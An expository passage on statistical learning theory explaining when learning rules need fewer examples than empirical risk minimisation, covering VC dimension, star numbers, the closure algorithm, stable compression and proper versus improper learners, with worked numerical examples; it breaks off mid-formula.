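# When other learning rules need less data than empirical risk minimisation

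## What is empirical risk minimisation, and what would it mean to beat it?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard learning rule in the theory of machine learning. Given a set of candidate prediction functions, it outputs one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the theory behind it around 1970, and Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning became the usual way to state what a learner achieves. For binary classification, the task of sorting objects into two kinds, the theory shows that if any rule can learn from a given set of candidates, ERM can too, with enough data.

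For some sets of candidates, certain versions of ERM need more examples than the best rule does, and for other sets, every version does. Outside binary classification, ERM never succeeds on some problems where another rule does.

### The setting

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the subject with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. Each papaya is a point x (two numbers) with a label y, which is 1 for tasty and 0 for not. A pair (x, y) is an example. The theory assumes that the training examples and all later papayas are drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D. A hypothesis h is a function from points to labels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya drawn from D, which the newcomer can't compute because D is unknown. The newcomer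 can compute its training error, which is the fraction of the training examples that it mislabels.

A function with low training error can still predict badly on new examples. Suppose that half of all papayas are tasty and that no two are alike. A function that repeats the labels in the sample and labels every other papaya "not tasty" makes no training errors, but it is wrong about half of all new papayas. So the learner chooses a hypothesis class H before seeing the sample, such as all upright rectangles in the colour–softness plane, with the points inside a rectangle labelled tasty. The learner is then judged against the best hypothesis in H. L* is that hypothesis's error on the true distribution, and the learner's excess risk is its own true error minus L*.

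A learner PAC-learns H if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a number m such that, for any distribution D, m examples are enough to give it a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner must be allowed to fail with some probability δ because the sample may, by bad luck, consist of the same papaya repeated. It must also be allowed some error ε, since even a representative sample misses some fine detail of D. The smallest m that works is called the sample complexity, which does not measure computing time.

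This guarantee makes sense only in the realizable case, where some member of H makes no errors. The agnostic case drops that assumption, so two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and the learner is guaranteed only a true error of at most L* + ε.

### One name, many rules

ERM outputs a member of H with the lowest training error, and usually many members tie for the lowest. For example, each hypothesis might be an interval on a line that labels the points inside it 1 and all other points 0. If the sample has label 1 at the points 4 and 5, and label 0 at 1 and 9, then any interval that starts between 1 and 4 and ends between 5 and 9 fits perfectly. One ERM returns the tightest interval around the positive points, another returns the widest that the negative points allow, and a third picks one at random. The hypotheses that fit the sample without error form the version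 space. In the realizable case, an ERM is a rule that picks from the version space, and is also called a consistent learner.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, remarks that ERM is for this reason not quite an algorithm, but sets the point aside because the classical analysis holds however one breaks ties. Tie-breaking can, however, affect how many examples a learner needs. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows, in a setting modelled on systems that write out their reasoning step by step, that even choosing uniformly at random from the version space, which looks neutral, can be logarithmically worse than the best learner.

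### A first guarantee, with numbers

For a finite class in the realizable case the classical analysis takes a few lines. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). An ERM can output a bad hypothesis only if at least one bad hypothesis fits the whole sample. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances, so at most |H|·e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

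m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 4.6, and the bound is 369 examples. Going from a million hypotheses to a million million raises it only to 645, while keeping the original million and halving ε doubles it to 737. The bound therefore grows much faster with the required accuracy than with the size of the class.

The argument excludes every bad hypothesis at once, so the guarantee holds for every ERM, whichever surviving hypothesis it outputs. It also means the bound is no smaller for an ERM that chooses carefully among the survivors. The papaya rectangles show how much this way of counting can overstate the number of examples needed. If each of the four sides is stored as a 64-bit number, there are at most 2^256 rectangles, and the bound is 3,642 examples at the same ε and δ.

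One ERM returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the tasty papayas in the sample. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it can err only in the margin between the two. If the sample has a point in each of four strips of probability ε/4, one along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, the error is at most ε. The chance that a sample of m examples misses some strip is at most 4e^(−εm/4). An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* derives from this that 4 ln(4/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is 480 here, without rounding the sides to 64 bits. The 3,642 examples from the counting argument are also a sufficient number, not a necessary one, so other ERMs may need fewer too.

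### VC dimension and uniform convergence

For an infinite class H, we replace ln|H| with a measure based on how many different labellings H can produce on a finite set of points. H shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and the VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

Intervals have d = 2 because they can shatter two points but not three. Of the points 1 and 2, the interval from 0 to 3 contains both, 0 to 1.5 only the first, 1.5 to 3 only the second, and 3 to 4 neither. With three points, no interval can contain the outer two and leave out the middle one. Here d equals the number of parameters, but it doesn't always, since sine curves with a single adjustable frequency shatter sets of any size.

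When d is finite, the number of labellings H can produce on m points grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d in m. Intervals, for example, produce only 5,051 of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings of 100 points, so a counting argument can treat this infinite class much like a small finite one. But if H shatters a set of 2m points, the labels of m of them carry no information about the labels of the rest. For every learning rule there is then a realizable distribution on which, after m examples, its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no rule can learn it.

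The classical argument that finite d gives a guarantee for ERM uses uniform convergence. H has this property if, for every ε and δ, some number of examples ensures, whatever the distribution, that with probability at least 1 − δ the training error is within ε of the true error for all hypotheses in H at once. The bound covers all of H at once because a learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, while the law of large numbers applies only to a single hypothesis fixed beforehand.

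Suppose the training error and true error of every hypothesis in H differ by at most ε/2. The true error of an ERM's output is then at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no higher than the training error of the best hypothesis in H, which is at most L* + ε/2. So the output has true error at most L* + ε. As before, this holds however the ERM breaks ties.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning, as *Understanding Machine Learning* states it, puts these pieces together. For a class of functions with two labels, the following are equivalent:

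- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- Every ERM learns H, in the realizable and in the agnostic case.
- Some rule or other learns H, in either case.

The proof also needs a technical measurability condition, which Gupta (2026) weakened in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) shows that ERM can fail even at d = 1 without any such condition. The restriction to two labels matters more. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013) proved in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* that with infinitely many labels, some ERMs learn classes that other ERMs never learn.

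### Three sample complexities

The equivalence settles whether a class is learnable. To ask whether ERM wastes data, one has to compare numbers, and three of them matter. For a given H, ε and δ:

- The sample complexity of the best learner is the smallest number of examples with which any rule can keep the PAC promise. Its output may be any function, in H or not.
- The sample complexity of the best proper learner is the same number when the rule must always output a member of H. Rules free of this restriction are called improper.
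- The ERM sample complexity is the number that suffices for every ERM, and so for the worst one.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, set the best learner against the worst ERM in this way, and Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, do the same for the best learner and the best proper one. Every ERM is proper, so the numbers line up, with room for one more:

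best learner ≤ best proper learner ≤ best ERM ≤ worst ERM.

In binary classification the whole line spans at most a factor of order ln(1/ε).

All of these numbers refer to the hardest distribution for the rule in question. A single distribution would not give a useful comparison, because no rule can beat one that ignores the data and always outputs the best function for that distribution, even though that rule can do badly on others. Outperforming ERM on a handful of data sets therefore does not show that a rule beats it in this sense, and a rule with a smaller sample complexity may still lose to ERM on a particular data set.

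Theorems in this area also tend not to specify constant factors. Up to such factors, O(·) denotes an upper bound, Ω(·) a lower bound, and Θ(·) matching upper and lower bounds. Beating a rule therefore normally means improving on it by more than a constant factor.

### What "beating ERM" can mean

People who say that a rule beats ERM may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

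The weakest claim is that the rule beats the worst ERM. This is true whenever some way of breaking ties wastes data, and the winning rule may itself be an ERM. For half-spaces, the classifiers that divide n-dimensional space with a flat boundary, the support vector machine picks the separating boundary farthest from the nearest training points. This makes it an ERM in the realizable case, and Bousquet and colleagues proved that its sample complexity is within a constant factor of the best learner's. So no rule can beat every ERM on half-spaces by more than a constant factor, though some ERMs may do much worse.

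Beating every ERM is harder, because better tie-breaking no longer helps. In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) consider a learner that picks a vector of length at most 1 and is judged by a convex loss function instead of a count of mistakes. For any number m of examples, they construct a problem in 6m dimensions on which, with probability at least 1/2, only one vector minimises the training loss, so there are no ties to break, and that vector's excess risk is above a fixed constant. Yet adding a small penalty on the vector's length before minimising gives a rule that learns every problem of this kind, from a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension. This rule is proper, because its output is still one of the permitted vectors.

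The strongest claim is that a rule beats every proper learner. Such a rule must be improper, meaning that it can output a hypothesis outside H. The traditional reason for improper learning was to save computation, not data. But Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz constructed a class with infinitely many labels that an improper rule can learn and no proper rule can, even in the realizable case, where H contains a perfect hypothesis.

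A rule that beats every proper learner also beats every ERM, and a rule that beats every ERM also beats the worst one, but neither converse holds. Proving a gap requires a lower bound, meaning a distribution on which the losing rule needs more examples than the winning one. The claim then covers only the rules that the lower bound covers, which may be one badly chosen ERM, all ERMs, or all proper learners. A common mistake is to infer a gap from two upper bounds, even though a guarantee that covers all ERMs may be loose for most of them. For example, Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that a certain majority vote needs only O((d + ln(1/δ))/ε) examples on every class with two labels, whereas the classical guarantee for ERM multiplies d by an additional factor of ln(1/ε). Yet the vote does not beat every ERM on half-spaces. The following sections treat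 these claims separately, starting with the badly chosen ERM.

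## How much can a badly chosen consistent learner lose in binary classification?

In the realizable case, a badly chosen consistent learner needs more data than the best learner by at most a factor of order ln(1/ε), where ε is the target error. This logarithm is 4.6 at an error of 1% and 13.8 at one in a million. In some classes, a bad choice can lose the full factor, though in many of these a well-chosen consistent learner avoids the loss. In other classes, no consistent learner loses that much.

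### The two general bounds

*Learnability and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) builds on work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis to prove that O((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) examples are enough for every consistent learner. Summing over the bad hypotheses works for a finite class but fails when there are infinitely many of them, so the proof uses an imaginary second sample.

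Suppose some hypothesis with true error above ε fits all m training examples. If we draw m more examples, this hypothesis mislabels more than εm of them on average, and at least εm/2 of them with probability at least 1/2, provided m is above 2/ε. So the chance that some such hypothesis fits the training sample is at most twice the chance that some hypothesis makes no errors on the first m points and at least εm/2 on the second m. That event involves only 2m points, on which H produces at most (2em/d)^d labellings, where e ≈ 2.718.

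Now fix the 2m points and shuffle at random which half each one belongs to. If a labelling has k errors in total, all of them land in the second half with probability at most 2^(−k). Since k is at least εm/2, adding up over the labellings gives

P(some bad hypothesis fits the sample) ≤ 2 · (2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the right-hand side drops to δ at about 29,500 examples. The logarithm comes from the m inside (2em/d)^d. A larger sample is more likely to exclude each bad labelling, but it also creates more labellings to exclude. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) still gives this as the standard bound for an arbitrary ERM.

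For the lower bound, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, take d points that H shatters. They put probability 1 − 8ε on one point and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average only (d − 1)/4 draws of these rare points, so it has a fair chance of missing at least half of them. H allows every labelling of the missed points, so any learner gets half of them wrong on average over the possible targets. When the sample misses at least half the rare points, the expected error is therefore at least 2ε. The argument holds even for learners that have unlimited computing power or output functions outside H.

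A simpler argument gives the dependence on δ. If two hypotheses agree at one point and differ at another, and the second point has probability just above ε, then a sample of size m misses that point with probability about e^(−εm), and the learner has to guess its label. Together, the two arguments show that any learner needs Ω((d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples on any class of at least three hypotheses. Hanneke's majority vote, covered in a later section, matches this order on every class, so an ERM that needs the extra logarithm uses more data than necessary.

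The bounds alone can't show that any ERM needs the extra factor of ln(1/ε). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' lower bound is 28 examples, and the upper bound is 29,500. The upper bound is about a thousand times larger, which is far more than ln(1/ε), and most of that gap comes from loose constants. A small example shows that some ERMs do need the logarithmic factor.

### A thousand points and ten mistakes

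Let the domain have N = 1,000 points and let H contain every subset of at most d = 10 of them. A subset labels its members 1 and all other points 0. H shatters any 10 points but no 11, so its VC dimension is 10. Let the distribution be uniform and the target be the empty set, so every example has label 0. A hypothesis then fits the sample if and only if it contains none of the sampled points.

One ERM outputs a largest set consistent with the sample. As long as at least 10 points are unseen, it wrongly labels 10 of them as positive, so its error is 10/1,000 = 0.01.

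How long this takes is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. When j points are unseen, a draw hits one of them with probability j/N, so the average wait for a new point is N/j draws. Adding up the waits from j = 1,000 down to j = 10 gives

N · (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 4,657 examples,

which is close to N ln(N/d) ≈ 4,605. The standard deviation is about 315. For 99% confidence that the error has fallen below 0.01, this ERM needs roughly 5,500 examples.

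Another ERM outputs the smallest consistent set, which consists of the positive points in the sample. Here that set is empty, so this ERM has zero error even with no examples.

This comparison favours the second ERM because the target is its default answer. So let the target be any set of 10 points, with any probabilities p₁, …, p₁₀. The smallest-set ERM errs only on target points that the sample missed, so its expected error is the sum of the ten terms pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^m. Each term is below 1/(em) for any pᵢ. The expected error is therefore below 10/(em), with no logarithmic factor, for every target in the class and every distribution. With 368 or more examples, this bound is less than 0.01.

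For general ε, take N = d/ε points. The largest-set ERM then needs about N ln(N/d) = (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples, which is the leading term of the upper bound for all consistent learners. Auer and Ortner (2007) proved the lower bound this way in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, showing that after N ln(1/(16ε)) examples, more than d points are still unseen with probability above 1/2. At d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that formula gives only 1,833 examples, because the proof loses a constant factor to keep the inequalities simple. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues credit Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth with an earlier proof that for every d, some consistent learner needs the extra ln(1/ε) factor on some class.

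Even choosing at random from the version space does nearly as badly as an ERM designed to mark as many unseen points as it can, because most sets of at most 10 points have close to 10 members. After about 3,900 examples, some 20 points are still unseen. A random consistent set then contains 8.5 of them on average, for an error of 0.0085. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* similarly shows that the number of examples random choice needs can grow with the length of the longest permitted output, while the number the best learner needs does not depend on that length.

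The loss also depends on the required confidence. Ignoring constants, the ratio of the two bounds is (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (d + ln(1/δ)). For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is 3.5. If δ is 10^(−20) instead, it is only 1.6, because both learners then need much of their data just to reach that confidence.

### The closure algorithm

The smallest-set ERM is an example of the closure algorithm, which applies to intersection-closed classes. In such a class, the intersection of any two hypotheses, viewed as sets of positive points, is also in the class. The closure algorithm outputs the intersection of all hypotheses that contain the positive examples. For the papaya rectangles in the previous section, this intersection is the smallest rectangle around the tasty papayas. Conjunctions of yes-or-no conditions also form an intersection-closed class.

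The closure algorithm's output is always a subset of the target set, so the algorithm never errs on a negative point and can ignore the negative examples. The output may not belong to H, as when H contains only open intervals and their intersection is closed. Auer and Ortner show that adding all the missing intersections to H does not raise its VC dimension, so one can treat the closure algorithm as an ERM for the slightly larger class.

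Auer and Ortner also proved that the closure algorithm learns every intersection-closed class from O((d log d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples, which replaces a factor of log(1/ε) with log d. For many such classes they removed the log d factor too. In any intersection-closed class, at most d of the positive examples determine the closure. For a rectangle, one can take the outermost point on each side. If the leftmost of these is deleted, the others are still outermost on their sides, and a new point becomes the leftmost. When one can always choose the determining points so that deleting one leaves the others in the chosen set, e(d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, up to rounding. Auer and Ortner also found a class on four points where no such choice exists, and they left the general case open.

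Darnstädt (2014), in *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, proved that the closure algorithm needs only O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples on every intersection-closed class. The proof uses the region where consistent hypotheses disagree. The closure algorithm labels a point 1 only if every consistent hypothesis does, so it errs on every point in this region that lies inside the target.

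Restrict attention to points inside the target, and let r be the probability of the disagreement region after half the sample. About rm/2 of the remaining examples fall in it. All later errors lie in it too, because the version space only shrinks. Applying the classical bound inside the region, with n = rm/2 examples, gives a final error of order

r · (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n = (2/m) · (d ln(rm/(2d)) + ln(1/δ)).

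If r is of order d/m, the logarithm is a constant. For the closure algorithm, r equals the error at the halfway point, so an induction over doubling sample sizes keeps r that small. The induction doesn't work for the largest-set ERM, because its error can be much smaller than r. In the thousand-point example with the empty target, about 135 points are unseen after 2,000 examples. Classifiers in the version space disagree on all of them, but the ERM mislabels only 10.

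*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2016) derives the same result from the fact that the closure algorithm's error region never grows as examples arrive. The proof bounds the error by (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, this requires about 30,100 examples, slightly more than the 29,500 that the classical bound requires for any ERM. The new bound therefore improves on the classical one only at smaller ε, even though the closure algorithm itself does far better than the worst ERM.

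Small hypotheses are not better in general. If a class is closed under unions rather than intersections, the same theorem applies after swapping the two labels, and the ERM to use is then the one that outputs the largest consistent set.

### Support vector machines and stable compression

Half-spaces are not closed under intersection, since two of them generally meet in a wedge. But a few examples determine the output of the support vector machine, as they do for the closure algorithm. In n dimensions, n + 1 examples are enough to fix the separating boundary with the widest margin.

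A sample compression scheme of size ℓ keeps at most ℓ examples from a sample and reconstructs from them a function that labels the whole sample correctly. The scheme is stable if deleting an example it did not keep never changes which examples it keeps. The support vector machine gives a stable scheme of size n + 1, and the closure algorithm gives one of size d.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis knew that stability controls the average error. Take m + 1 examples, hide one at random and predict its label from the rest. If the hidden example is not among the ℓ that the scheme would have kept from all m + 1, hiding it does not change the predictor, and the prediction is correct. So the expected error is at most ℓ/(m + 1). This gives only a weak guarantee for unlucky samples. Markov's inequality gives a bound of ℓ/(δm) with probability 1 − δ, which for δ = 0.01 is a hundred times as large. In 1974 Vapnik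 and Chervonenkis asked in effect whether the support vector machine also achieves the optimal bound with high probability.

Bousquet and colleagues answered yes with a short argument. Split the sample into 2ℓ blocks of about equal size. The kept examples lie in at most ℓ blocks, so some choice of ℓ blocks contains them all. By stability, the learner would have produced the same function from those blocks alone. The other ℓ blocks then act as a fresh test set of at least (m − 2ℓ)/2 examples, on which the function makes no errors. For one fixed choice of blocks, a function with error above ε passes such a test with probability at most e^(−ε(m−2ℓ)/2). There are fewer than 4^ℓ ways to choose ℓ blocks out of 2ℓ, so with probability at least 1 − δ

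error < (2/(m − 2ℓ)) · (ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

This proof replaces the classical proof's (2em/d)^d with 4^ℓ, which does not depend on m, so the bound has no log(1/ε) factor. For half-spaces the result is Θ((n + log(1/δ))/ε). Compression without stability is not enough to guarantee this, because, as Bousquet and colleagues note, Floyd and Warmuth showed in 1995 that the factor is sometimes unavoidable for general compression schemes.

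The constants are also much smaller. For the class of subsets with at most 10 points, ℓ is 10, and at ε = δ = 0.01 the bound shows that 3,714 examples are enough for the closure algorithm on every target and distribution. The largest-set ERM needs more than that, roughly 5,500, on the uniform distribution alone. So in this class the two ERMs differ in actual numbers of examples as well as in orders of magnitude.

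### The star number

The closure algorithm and the support vector machine each choose a particular hypothesis from the version space. In some classes this choice matters much less, and a quantity called the star number identifies these classes. Hanneke and Yang (2014) introduced it in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* to study learners that choose which labels to request. The star number s of H is the largest integer for which there are points x₁, …, xₛ, a central hypothesis h₀ in H and hypotheses h₁, …, hₛ in H such that each hᵢ differs from h₀ at xᵢ but at none of the other chosen points. If there is no largest integer, s is infinite.

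In the thousand-point class, h₀ can be the empty set and hᵢ the set containing only the i-th point, so s is 1,000. The coupon collector argument also applies to any class with a large star number. Suppose h₀ is the target and about 1/ε star points, or all of them if there are fewer, each have probability ε. An ERM can output hᵢ until the sample contains xᵢ, so the worst ERM has error ε until the sample contains all these points.

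The star number is always at least d, because a shattered set is also a star set, but d puts no upper limit on it. Hanneke and Yang work out several cases:

| Class | VC dimension | Star number |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 2 |
| Intervals in [0, 1] of width at least 0.1 | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| Intervals of any width | 2 | infinite |
| Half-spaces in n ≥ 2 dimensions | n + 1 | infinite |

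If intervals can have any width, a learner that has seen only negative points can put a tiny interval around any single unseen point. If intervals must be at least 0.1 wide, it can't do this once the sample has no gaps that wide. With half-spaces, a learner can isolate any single point when the points lie on a circle, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

Hanneke proved that the worst ERM needs at most

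O((d log(min(s/d, 1/ε)) + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples, where the logarithm counts as 1 if it would be smaller. The proof uses the same halving argument as for the closure algorithm. At most s of the examples in any sample determine its version space, so the probability of the disagreement region falls like s/m. Putting r = s/m into the earlier formula turns ln(rm/d) into ln(s/d). For the intervals of width at least 0.1, that logarithm never exceeds 2.4, however small ε is, while for intervals of any width it continues to grow as ln(1/ε).

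With the matching lower bound, this gives an exact criterion for how fast errors shrink as the sample size m grows. If the star number s is finite, every ERM has error of order 1/m in the worst case over distributions. If s is infinite, the best guarantee that covers all ERMs is of order (log m)/m. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) gives the sample complexity of ERM as Θ((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) and calls the logarithm unavoidable. This is correct for the hardest classes of each VC dimension, but if a class has a finite star number, the formula overstates how many examples ERM needs at small ε.

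The criterion determines the size of the loss less exactly. The lower bound for the worst ERM has d + log(min(s, 1/ε)) where the upper bound has d log(min(s/d, 1/ε)), and Hanneke notes that each is the true order for some classes. There are also classes where the choice of ERM changes the amount of data needed by at most a constant factor, with the same constant for all of them. In October 2026, *Learning a Group Element from Its Action* proved this for a family of classes with many labels, in which the learner must identify an unknown member of a symmetry group from how it moves points.

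An infinite star number implies that some ERM needs the extra log(1/ε) term, but not that every ERM does. In the class of single points on the natural numbers, each hypothesis labels exactly one number positive. Here d is 1 and s is infinite, so the worst ERM needs order (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The class isn't intersection-closed, since two different single points have an empty intersection, and a proper learner that has seen only negative examples must still label some number positive. Bousquet and colleagues have it choose the number just after the largest one in the sample. That largest example determines the output, so the rule is a stable compression scheme of size 1 and achieves the optimal order log(1/δ)/ε. The rule requires a next number, which may not exist on a finite set of points. If the set has about 1/ε points, even the best proper learner needs the extra log(1/ε)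 term.

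## When must a good learner output something outside the class?

For some binary classes, every proper learner needs the extra factor of ln(1/ε), however carefully it breaks ties, so the best learner must be improper. Staying inside H is a much greater disadvantage when a classifier must also be right on slightly altered inputs. In that setting, some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be learned by any proper learner, however much data it has, but an improper learner can learn them with about as many examples as ordinary learning requires.

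### Exactly ten points out of a thousand

The previous section used the class of all subsets of at most 10 out of 1,000 points. Now let H contain only the subsets of exactly 10 points. The VC dimension is still 10, because any labelling of 10 points can be extended to a set in H by adding positive points from the other 990. Let the target be a set A in H, with examples drawn uniformly from the 990 points outside A. The target has zero error, and every example is negative.

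A proper learner has to name 10 points, and each one outside A adds 1/990 to its error. To do well it must find A, but the sample never contains a point of A. After 1,000 examples, about 360 of the 990 points outside A have not appeared, so there are about 370 unseen points including A. If we draw A at random, each unseen point is equally likely to belong to it, so a learner that names 10 of them finds 0.27 points of A on average. It mislabels the other 9.73, for an error of 0.0098, compared with 0.0100 with no data. Halving the error takes about 4,500 examples, when only about 10 points outside A are still unseen.

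These figures are averages over A, so every proper learner does at least this badly on some target. The argument holds whether or not the learner fits the sample, so it also covers proper learners that are not ERMs.

The function that labels every point negative has zero error here without any data, but it is not in H. This function would have high error if the points of A had high probability. The smallest-set rule of the previous section has low error in both cases. It labels positive only the points labelled positive in the sample, and its expected error after 1,000 examples is below 0.0037 for every target and distribution. The rule is proper for the class of functions with at most 10 positive points, but for the class with exactly 10 it is improper until the sample contains every point of A.

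In the larger class, a learner needs the extra logarithmic factor in sample size only if it chooses its hypothesis badly. *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm* (Simon, 2015) gives a short version of Auer and Ortner's proof, in which the rule that needs the extra data always returns a largest consistent set. When H contains only sets of exactly 10 points, all are equally large, so no proper learner can avoid that choice. Whether a rule counts as improper therefore depends on which sets H contains, and adding the smaller sets makes a near-optimal rule proper without raising the VC dimension.

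With d/ε points in place of 1,000, the same argument shows that proper learners need on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples. For a fixed number of points, though, the logarithm stops growing once ε is small enough. To get a class whose proper learners pay at every ε, Bousquet and colleagues arrange the points in blocks of every size. Each hypothesis picks one block, labels exactly d − 1 of its points positive and the rest of it negative, and labels all other blocks positive. For a given ε, the hard distribution uses a block of about d/(4ε) points and leaves out the d − 1 positive ones. The first negative example reveals the block, but the learner must still name d − 1 points in it that it will never see. This class has VC dimension d, and every proper learner needs

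Ω((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples for every ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/100. Up to constants, this equals the classical upper bound for the worst ERM, so here the best proper learner and the worst ERM need the same order of data. The argument adapts a construction that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz devised for problems with many labels. Bousquet and colleagues describe the binary version as folklore that several people had found independently.

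### How many examples expose a contradiction

In the thousand-point class, "negative everywhere" is not a member of H, but a learner can't tell this from examples until it has seen more than 990 different points labelled negative. Until then, some hypothesis in H still fits. Two closely related numbers measure how many examples it takes to show that a labelling is outside a class.

The dual Helly number of H is the smallest k such that every set of labelled examples that no member of H fits has a subset of at most k examples that no member fits. The name comes from Eduard Helly's theorem that any finite collection of convex sets in n-dimensional space with no common point has a subcollection of at most n + 1 sets with no common point. The dual version replaces each convex set with the set of hypotheses that fit one labelled example.

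The hollow star number is the size of the largest finite list of labelled examples that no member of H fits, but where changing any single label gives a list that some member fits. The star number of the previous section has the same definition, except that some member of H must fit the original labelling (the centre of the star).

Both numbers are 991 when H consists of the subsets of exactly 10 out of 1,000 points. A labelling without direct contradictions fails to fit H only if it has at least 11 positive points or at least 991 negative ones. Eleven positive points form a hollow star of size 11. A list of 991 negative points forms one of size 991, because if any one of them becomes positive, that point and the 9 unlisted points form a set of exactly 10. If H also contains the smaller subsets, a labelling fails to fit only when it has at least 11 positive points, so both numbers fall to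 11.

| Class | VC dimension | Hollow star number |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 2 |
| Half-spaces in n dimensions | n + 1 | n + 2 |
| At most 10 out of 1,000 points | 10 | 11 |
| Exactly 1 out of N points | 1 | N |
| Exactly 10 out of 1,000 points | 10 | 991 |

Half-spaces have small hollow stars in every dimension, although their star number is infinite in two or more dimensions. In the plane, one hollow star consists of the three corners of a triangle, labelled positive, and its centre, labelled negative. No half-plane fits these four examples, but one does if any single label changes. The plane has no larger hollow star, because any set of labelled points that no half-plane fits contains four or fewer points that no half-plane fits. For intersection-closed classes, the hollow star number is at most d + 1.

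A large hollow star makes a proper learner need more data for the same reason as the thousand-point class. Suppose a hollow star has k examples, and let hᵢ be a hypothesis in H that fits all of them except the i-th. Suppose also that the target is one of these hypotheses, chosen at random, and that the data distribution gives its exceptional point probability zero and is uniform over the other points. Every member of H disagrees with the star somewhere, and it has zero error only if it disagrees at the target's exceptional point alone. The learner can't tell that point from other unseen ones until it has seen nearly all of the other k − 1 points, which takes about k ln k training examples.

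### What a bounded number guarantees

Bousquet and colleagues proved that, for a hollow star number k and every ε up to 1/k, any proper learner needs at least

Ω((d + log k + log(1/δ))/ε)

examples. If k is infinite, there are arbitrarily small values of ε at which any proper learner needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε). Such a class therefore has no proper stable compression scheme of bounded size, since that would give a proper learner without the logarithm. *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (2020) uses the lower bound to refute conjectures about how little a proper learner's output needs to reveal about its training sample.

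The upper bound starts from several hypotheses in H that vote on each label. The vote usually lies outside H, so the learner has to replace it with a member of H that agrees with it wherever it is nearly unanimous. Such a member exists if "nearly unanimous" means that fewer than 1/k of the hypotheses disagree with the vote, where k is the dual Helly number. If no member of H matched the vote on all of these points, then none would match it on some set of at most k of them. But fewer than 1/k of the voting hypotheses disagree with the vote at each point in that set, so at least one of them agrees with it on the whole set, which is a contradiction.

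The learner trains k + 1 hypotheses on overlapping parts of the sample and outputs a matching member of H. If only one of the k + 1 errs at some point, the vote there is correct and nearly unanimous, so the output is correct too. The output can err only where at least two of them err together, which is much rarer than a single error. Adding up over the roughly k²/2 pairs gives a bound of

O(k²(d log k + log(1/δ))/ε).

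This bound contains no log(1/ε). The learner may make mistakes on its training sample, but a variant that is an ERM achieves the same bound with k³ in place of k². So when k is bounded, some ERM also avoids the logarithm as ε shrinks.

Strictly, the upper bound depends on a third quantity, the projection number, which is the smallest k of at least 2 for which H always contains a matching hypothesis. The projection number lies between the hollow star number and the dual Helly number. All three are equal if the dual Helly number is finite or if H is closed, meaning that every infinite contradictory set of examples has a finite contradictory subset. So for a closed class, a proper learner can achieve the optimal dependence on ε if and only if the dual Helly number is finite.

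The criterion can fail for other classes. In the class of single points on the natural numbers, the hollow star number is 2 but the projection number is infinite, so the upper bound is vacuous. Yet the rule from the previous section is proper and optimal for this class. It returns the positive point if the sample contains it, and otherwise returns the number after the largest number in the sample. Adding the function that is negative everywhere makes the class closed and brings all three numbers to 2. Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the hollow star number determines the proper sample complexity of every class.

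Even where all three numbers agree, the bounds are far apart. The lower bound has log k where the upper bound has a factor of k². Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reduced the upper bound to

O((k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε),

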